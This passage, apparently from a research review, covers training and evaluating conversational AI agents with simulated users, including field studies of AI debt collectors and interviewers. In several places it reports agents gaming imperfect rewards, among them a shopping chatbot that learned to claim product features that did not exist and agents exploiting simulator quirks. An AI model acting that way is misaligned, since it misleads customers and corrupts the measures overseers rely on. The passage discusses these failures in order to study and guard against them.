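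In these studies, feelings predicted later results when nobody was training a negotiator to produce those feelings, so the studies don't show that a developer should simply reward an agent for satisfaction. An agent that learned to flatter its counterpart could raise the satisfaction rating and make it a weaker predictor of later dealings. This is the same problem as in the tutoring example, where the measure was solved problems.

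### Debt collection, followed for a year

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized comparison of conversations with a year of follow-up, which is rare. A Chinese consumer lender used both people and AI callers to chase late payments. The AI callers, which dated from 2021 to 2022, sorted a borrower's answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script in an obviously synthetic voice.

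Each month the company randomly selected a tenth of its larger cases. In half of these, AI made the calls from the second to the fifth day after the missed due date and people took over on the sixth. In the other half, people made all the calls. The study measures repayment as a percentage of the overdue amount, giving less weight to later payments.

| Days after the due date | Repayment shortfall when AI called first |
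|---|---|
| 2 | 9 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

The day 5 result correctly showed that AI was worse, but it greatly overstated the eventual loss on that payment. It also missed an effect on later payments. Among borrowers called only by people, 60% missed their next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those AI had called for the first four days. Among borrowers with at least twelve payments left, the difference was still 1.3 points at the twelfth, after almost a year of human calls.

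The shortfall lasted when AI kept the case. The company left nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to AI permanently, while people took over slightly larger ones by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above this limit and found a gap of about 9 points after a month and 5 after a year.

A promise to pay would be a natural outcome reward for a debt collector, because it comes at the end of the call and the callers were already trying to get one. In the randomized cases, AI obtained a promise in 21 percentage points fewer of the first calls that borrowers answered. When people called, borrowers who promised were 25 points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who didn't. A developer who applied this link to the AI callers would predict a shortfall in same-day payment of

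0.21 × 25 points ≈ 5 points

The actual shortfall was 18 points. Borrowers kept promises to AI less often, and the same-day payment rate was only 13 points higher among borrowers who made AI a promise than among those who didn't. Promises therefore predicted payment differently depending on whether a person or AI had obtained them, which violates Prentice's criterion. The calculation is rough because borrowers chose whether to promise, and the company counted promises to pay by the end of the next day only when people had obtained them.

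Improving the agent's early results didn't help much either. The company upgraded its AI several times and randomly assigned cases among the versions in use. By day 5, the fourth version had collected 3 points more than the first, which a developer who rewarded the AI for money collected by then would have counted as a clear success. On day 6, people took over both sets of cases, and the lead shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.2 points because the borrowers left over from the better AI were harder to collect from. Repayment did not differ significantly after six months or after a year.

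The effects of other weak starts soon disappeared. Borrowers first called on a weekend paid 1.5 points less that day, and those first called by an inexperienced caller paid 1.1 points less. Choi and colleagues therefore suspect that contact with a machine is particularly damaging, but they can't be sure, because even these human callers were far more effective than the AI.

The early shortfall overstated the eventual shortfall on one payment and did not indicate the effect on the next twelve payments. Modern voice agents may do better than scripted ones, but this finding doesn't depend on how good the callers were.

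### Job interviews, followed for a month

Early and later results agreed much better in a hiring experiment. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent that said it was an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every applicant's interview and standardized test and decided whom to hire.

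| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Most of the company's recruiters had not expected this result, with 48% predicting in a survey that retention would be lower after AI interviews and only 13% predicting it would be higher. The percentages for each interview group include all its applicants, even those who refused to talk to a machine (about 5% of AI interviews) and those whose call failed for technical reasons (about 7%).

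AI interviews raised the share of applicants still at work a month into the job by slightly more than the extra offers alone would predict. After human interviews, 53% of offers led to someone who was still at work at that point. At that rate, 5.17% of AI-interviewed applicants would have been employed after a month, but the actual figure was 5.42%. Recruiters scored these applicants higher than applicants they had interviewed themselves. If they had merely become more lenient, more of the new employees should have dropped out.

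Among people who started work, retention was 82% in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage for AI among these people, but the paper's figure is for people who had accepted an offer. AI's whole advantage after an offer therefore came from more people turning up and completing the checks and training.

Transcripts suggest that the offers held up because the AI covered more topics, an average of 6.8 of 14 possible topics compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, and because applicants' answers had more of the features associated with offers after human interviews. In their 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel also report that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

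A month is still early in an industry where, by American estimates, up to 60% of call-centre workers leave each year. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. A job offer is also a better surrogate than most conversation outcomes, because a person decides it after reading the transcript and seeing the test score. The AI interviewer could not make that decision itself, whereas an agent in training can often influence its own score directly.

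### Simulating what happens afterwards

A simulated borrower can promise to pay, but the simulation ends before the money is due. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models conceded more than human negotiators. This finding is useful for understanding the terms of a deal, but researchers would need to follow real borrowers to learn whether they keep to those terms or pay their next bill. More realistic dialogue wouldn't help, because those payments come after the conversation.

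One remedy is to continue the simulation after the conversation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots with simulated customers who chose among three products with hidden features. Normally the customer rates the chatbot right after the conversation. In their method, the customer rates it only after a program reveals the consequence of the purchase, such as the television lacking the 8K resolution the customer needed.

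They scored each decision separately from the rating. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $400 scores 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero, partly because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

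Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in the two ways:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

From the first row alone, a developer would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good. The other rows are strong evidence that simulating a consequence can improve results with people, at least in this setting. Participants chose their questions from a short menu, read answers written in advance and bought nothing with their own money. The "later" outcome was a message shown minutes after the decision.

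The method is hard to exploit because the program can determine the outcome without using what the chatbot said. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so once the customer has chosen one, persuasion can't change the result. Liang and colleagues point out that even if the program is inaccurate, the chatbot has no reason to distort the program's errors.

That protection disappears when the conversation changes the person. Whether a pupil passes next month depends on how the lesson changed the pupil's understanding, and whether a borrower pays next month may depend on how the call felt. A program must read the conversation to represent these effects, but then what people say can distort its predictions. For example, a tutor might discover that getting pupils to say "I'll revise this tonight" makes the program predict a pass. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes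 with several stages will need other forms of simulation.

Extending the simulation also lets errors accumulate over more steps. If each simulated reply can differ from people's by a total variation distance of 0.05, the bound derived earlier allows a transfer gap of 0.40 after ten replies. Adding twelve monthly decisions to pay or not, with the same error, raises the bound to 0.68. The effect of the AI calls on later payments was only 1 to 2 percentage points. The true error may be far below the bound, but to detect an effect this small, a simulator must estimate the difference between two agents very accurately.

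Developers could instead stop the simulation at the end of the conversation and predict later outcomes with a surrogate index fitted to real records. This would have worked fairly well with the hiring company's records but failed with the lender's records of human calls, because borrowers were less likely to keep promises made to an AI. Developers could not have distinguished these two cases in advance using the older records. Sigerson and colleagues prefer surrogates learned from past experiments for this reason, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn from.

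Completed experiments can at least expose a bad simulation of later behaviour. The lender's data would make a demanding test. To match them, simulated borrowers would have to repay less at first if their first call came from AI, from an inexperienced person or at a weekend, but a year later only the AI calls should still reduce repayment. A simulator would fail if the effects of all three kinds of call soon faded or if they all lasted.

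## Using simulated outcomes as a reward and checking them against people

How accurate a simulator has to be depends on how a developer uses its scores. Even a crude simulator can expose serious failures. A developer who uses the scores to choose between agents needs the simulator's errors to be about the same for each agent. Training on the scores requires the errors to be about the same for every policy that training might reach.

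### Finding failures

If a simulated caller asks for another customer's address and the agent gives it out, the developer has found a real problem, even if hardly any real callers would ask. The simulator only has to produce the situation, because the developer can judge the agent's reply by reading the transcript. If the situation is unrealistic, the developer loses a few minutes of reading.

Simulation is especially useful for rare or dangerous situations. Suppose one customer in 2,000 tells a shopping assistant about thoughts of suicide. A test with 400 customers has only an 18% chance of including such a conversation, and no responsible researcher would recruit people in that state to try out an unproven agent. A developer can simulate a thousand of these conversations at little cost. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that developers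 can steer towards particular cases, such as a traveller who has forgotten a passport number.

But steering can invalidate the test. A simulated customer told to end up frustrated will do so even if the agent is flawless, so the conversation can't show whether the agent calms people down. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend specifying only what is true of the customer before the conversation, such as low patience, and letting frustration grow or fade in response to the agent.

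Finding no failures in simulation is weak evidence that an agent won't fail with real customers, because simulated customers may never try tactics that real ones will, such as the forged documents that defeated the newsroom's vending agent.

### Choosing between agents and training them

When a developer compares two agents, any error that affects both equally cancels out. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error cancels in comparisons between countries, using survey answers instead of conversations. Six language models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. But the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for a single country to 16.6 for the difference between two, because the difference combines both countries' remaining errors.

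Comparisons between agents can also mislead because an agent can change who the simulated customer is. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that simulated users with the same persona can end up with different attributes when they receive different treatments. Even attributes that no treatment could change, such as race, can differ between the groups. An agent that writes formally might therefore end up with better-educated simulated customers than the agent it is compared with, and score higher because of them. Specifying more of the relevant attributes in the persona reduces these differences.

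A simulated comparison can also get the size of a difference wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used language models to predict the results of experiments from the website Upworthy. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating them against human results closed the gap, but the researchers warn that nobody can verify such a calibration for a new kind of change without human results.

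A simulator that ranks existing agents correctly can still fail as a source of reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Suh and colleagues point out that this also applies to trained user models, which learn to imitate people in particular kinds of conversation. As the agent changes, its conversations become less like those, the simulated replies become less realistic, and the agent can learn to exploit them.

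### Safeguards during training

One safeguard is to train with several simulators, so that exploiting one simulator's quirk isn't rewarded overall. In the earlier bargaining example, repeating a price earned $81 with the faulty simulator but $45 with people, while normal bargaining earned $60. If the seller practises equally with that simulator and two accurate ones, repetition earns an average of $57 and training discourages it, but if two of the three share the fault, the average rises to $69 and training favors repetition. Simulators built on similar language models may well share faults, as the six models in Zerhoudi's study did.

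Developers can also vary the customers within one simulator. Phan and colleagues trained their simulated customers to show 13 difficult behaviours, including judging the agent by criteria they never mention and gradually changing the requirements. Agents trained with these customers averaged 29.5 with unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained on GPT-5.5, but the study did not test them with people. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that current simulators still miss much of the diversity of real users, and that assistants trained on them serve underrepresented users poorly.

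Varied customers require a change to the training method. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares conversations within a group, so an agent could lose reward just because it was given an impatient customer. Suh and colleagues avoided this by using the same customer persona for every conversation in a group.

As another safeguard, developers can use the cross-simulator testing described earlier, keeping one simulator out of training. A higher score with that reserved simulator doesn't prove that the assistant improved with people. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, one assistant gained 12 points out of 100 with a reserved user model even though people did not prefer it to the original. The assistant they did prefer gained 22. A reserved simulator also becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to choose a version, because the score of the chosen version tends to overstate its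 quality (the optimizer's curse).

A penalty for departing from human-like behaviour works differently. It keeps the agent in situations that the simulator's human data covers. Suppose a developer has measured the transfer gap for one policy, and a new policy would produce the same conversation at least 95% of the time, both with the simulator and with people. Each average score can then change by at most 5 points, so the gap can grow by at most 10. The best evidence for such a penalty is the Diplomacy tournament described earlier.

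For service agents and tutors, this kind of penalty requires good records of human staff. A developer without them can instead penalise distance from an earlier version of the system that people have tested. Limiting the size of each update, as Phan and colleagues do, does not replace such a penalty, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

Suh and colleagues also suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing it for only a few turns. With the earlier error of 0.05 per reply, this cuts the maximum gap from 0.40 after ten replies to 0.10 after two. But an agent trained on only two more turns may never learn to ask a question whose benefit appears in the fifth.

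Finally, developers can test saved versions of the agent with people and stop training when the human results stop improving. In Liao and colleagues' item game, a human test after each round would have caught the third-round drop that barely appeared in self-play scores. Suh and colleagues trained until the simulated reward levelled off, so an earlier version might have done better than the assistant that failed to improve with people. The chosen version needs a new test, because the score that got it chosen is probably too high.

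### Learning from live users

Real users can also replace the simulator in training. In 2011, *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, by Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, described a telephone system trained on calls from crowd workers. The callers had tasks such as finding a Cambridge pub that allowed children and had a television. After each call they pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system began by acting at random and updated its policy after every call.

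After a dialogue system had trained on only 680 calls, callers reported success about as often as they did with a policy trained on a simulator, and the difference was not statistically significant. Conventional methods needed around 100,000 dialogues to train such a system. This learning method needed fewer dialogues because it applied what it learned in one situation to similar ones. The problem was also small, since the policy used four features of the conversation to choose among eleven actions.

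The method also reduced the risk to callers. Many learning systems explore by occasionally taking a random action, even one that has already worked badly. Gašić and colleagues' system instead estimated each action's value and how uncertain that estimate was. Before each move, it drew a random value for each action from that action's plausible range and took the action with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes tried actions whose value was uncertain but hardly ever chose one that was clearly bad.

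The experiment continued for 2,960 calls with 252 people. After about 1,500 calls, the callers' ratings no longer reflected whether they had received all the information their task required. Callers rated 26% of incomplete calls as successful when the system acted at random, 57% during training and 68% with the simulator-trained policy. Gašić and colleagues suggest that failures are obvious when a system behaves erratically and harder to notice once it behaves sensibly. Learning from real people therefore removes the simulator's error, but using their ratings as the reward can still introduce a large error.

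The researchers could identify the wrong ratings because they had assigned the tasks. A policy trained only on calls where the rating matched the actual result did better in simulation than one trained on all the calls. A company with real customers usually doesn't know exactly what each caller wanted, so it can't filter ratings this way.

Language models have far more possible actions, and an untrained policy can be unpleasant to talk to. Su, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) note in *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* that poor early performance is a particular problem with real users. They worked on algorithms that need fewer conversations and on starting training from existing data.

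*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed set of existing conversations, using users' replies as feedback. The models improved, but the paper leaves continuous learning from a deployed model to future work. Suh and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers train mostly on a simulator, occasionally release the agent to collect new conversations, and retrain the simulator on them.

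### Correcting many simulated scores with a few human ones

Developers can combine a large simulated test with a small human one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for correcting many easily obtained predictions with a few accurate measurements. Here the predictions are simulated outcomes and the measurements are outcomes with people.

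Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated conversations, each with its own scenario. The developer then picks 400 scenarios at random from the same source and runs each one twice, once with the simulator and once with a person. The agent succeeds in 78% of these simulated conversations and 62% of the human ones, so the simulator overstates success by 16 points. The corrected estimate is

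80% − (78% − 62%) = 64%

The result is 2 points above the human average because the simulator did slightly worse on the 400 scenarios than on the 10,000, which suggests the 400 were a little harder than usual.

Whether this estimate is more precise than the human results alone depends on how well the simulator predicts which scenarios people will fail. Its standard error is

√(variance of (simulated − human outcome) / 400 + variance of simulated outcome / 10,000)

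If the matched outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 2.4 for the 400 human results alone. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 550 human conversations. If the correlation is only 0.2, the standard error rises to 2.9 points, and the developer would do better to use the human results alone. In this example, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds about 0.44.

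Existing simulators may not reach that level. In *SimulatorArena*, simulated and human ratings of individual conversations had rank correlations of only 0.33 to 0.36, though these are a rough guide to yes-or-no outcomes. Averaging several simulated conversations for each scenario should raise the correlation by reducing randomness, and Persson and colleagues recommend this for language-model predictions generally.

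Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve much of the problem by giving the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly:

estimate = 62% + w × (80% − 78%)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The best weight depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | Best weight | Estimate | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight |
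|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 62.5% | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 63.4% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |

With the best weight, a weak simulator does no harm, but it helps very little. At a correlation of 0.35, the developer would need about 12% fewer human conversations.

The developer has to estimate the weight from the same human results, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed outcomes, weighting helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human results. The correlation must exceed 0.05 with 400 results and 0.24 with 20, so the method is less reliable when there are few human results.

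In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired real and simulated trials of robots handling objects, which reduced the number of real trials they needed by 20% to 25%. They also report a case in which the simulation was too inaccurate to help.

The basic method is valid even if the simulator is poor, but it assumes that the matched scenarios are a random sample. A developer who gives people only the easy scenarios will get a misleading correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists variants for non-random samples.

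### Why a new policy needs a new correction

The 16-point correction applies only to the agent the developer tested. Suppose further training raises the agent's simulated success rate from 80% to 90%. Subtracting 16 points would give a predicted success rate of 74% with people, but if the gap has grown to 30 points, the actual rate is 60%.

An old correction can also hide a real improvement. In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, a shopping agent recommends one of two items. Customers buy the better item 80% of the times it is recommended, and the other item 20% of the times it is. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its customers bought something. Developers label the recorded conversations by outcome and train a simulator to play a customer with a given label. Half of the labels are purchases, so the simulated success rate is 50%, which is correct for the old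 agent.

The simulator still predicts a 50% purchase rate for a new agent that always recommends the better item, although 80% of real customers would buy it. The correction measured with the old agent is zero, so it misses the entire 30-point improvement. Training the simulator only on what was known about customers before the conversation avoids this particular error.

Corrections for a simulator's error sometimes carry over to new settings. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for five others, which reduced the error from 19.4 points to 12.9. The questions and models were the same for all twelve countries. Training, however, changes the agent's behaviour, and that behaviour may be what causes the simulator's error, so a correction measured before training may not work afterwards.

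### A schedule of human tests and what it costs

A developer who trains on simulated outcomes should therefore test with people before, during and after training. The schedule below is for a hypothetical tutor and uses *SimulatorArena*'s cost of $5.33 per human tutoring conversation.

| Stage | Conversations with people | Cost | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 with the current agent, matched with simulated ones | $2,132 | Whether the simulator predicts outcomes well enough to use |
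| At three points during training | 200 with each saved version | $3,198 | Whether to continue, stop or repair the simulator |
| After training | 800, randomly split between the old and new agents | $4,264 | Whether to release the new agent |

The total is 1,800 conversations and just under $10,000. One pass through Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training problems takes roughly 16,000 conversations. Training directly on people would cost about $85,000 for that many conversations, while simulating them would cost about $1,400 at *SimulatorArena*'s price of $0.09 each.

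The schedule can catch only large problems. The final test has about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the agents, and the tests during training are less sensitive. Detecting smaller differences would take the much larger samples described for tutoring trials. The budget covers only outcomes measured at the end of the conversation, so evaluating a tutor would also require a delayed exam. After release, the developer would have to keep testing a random sample of conversations, because customers adapt.

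Extra tests can focus on scenarios where several simulators disagree. Zerhoudi tried this with the country comparisons, counting an estimate as wrong if it was more than 10 points off. In the cases the data could settle, 63.7% of estimates were wrong. Setting aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement reduced this only to 54.8%, because the models often made the same error. Such tests should supplement the random sample, not replace it.

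Tests with people need careful design too. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) criticises the human test in *UserRL* for having only five participants and a simplified procedure that could leak answers to the agent.

Every human test exposes people to an agent that may be worse than the one it would replace. Developers can start with paid adults who act out invented cases, since they risk little more than their time. But these adults may behave differently from customers with their own money at stake. Tests with real customers or pupils are more informative but can do harm. Researchers can limit the harm by telling participants that the agent is unfinished, letting them switch to a person at any time, and stopping the test if failures reach a rate set in advance. Pupils who had the worse tutor should get the lesson again.

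Releasing a new agent without testing it on people still puts people at risk. If the agent fails 10 percentage points more often than the old one, testing it on 400 people causes about 40 extra failures. Releasing it untested to 100,000 customers causes about 10,000, and none of those customers agreed to take part in an experiment.
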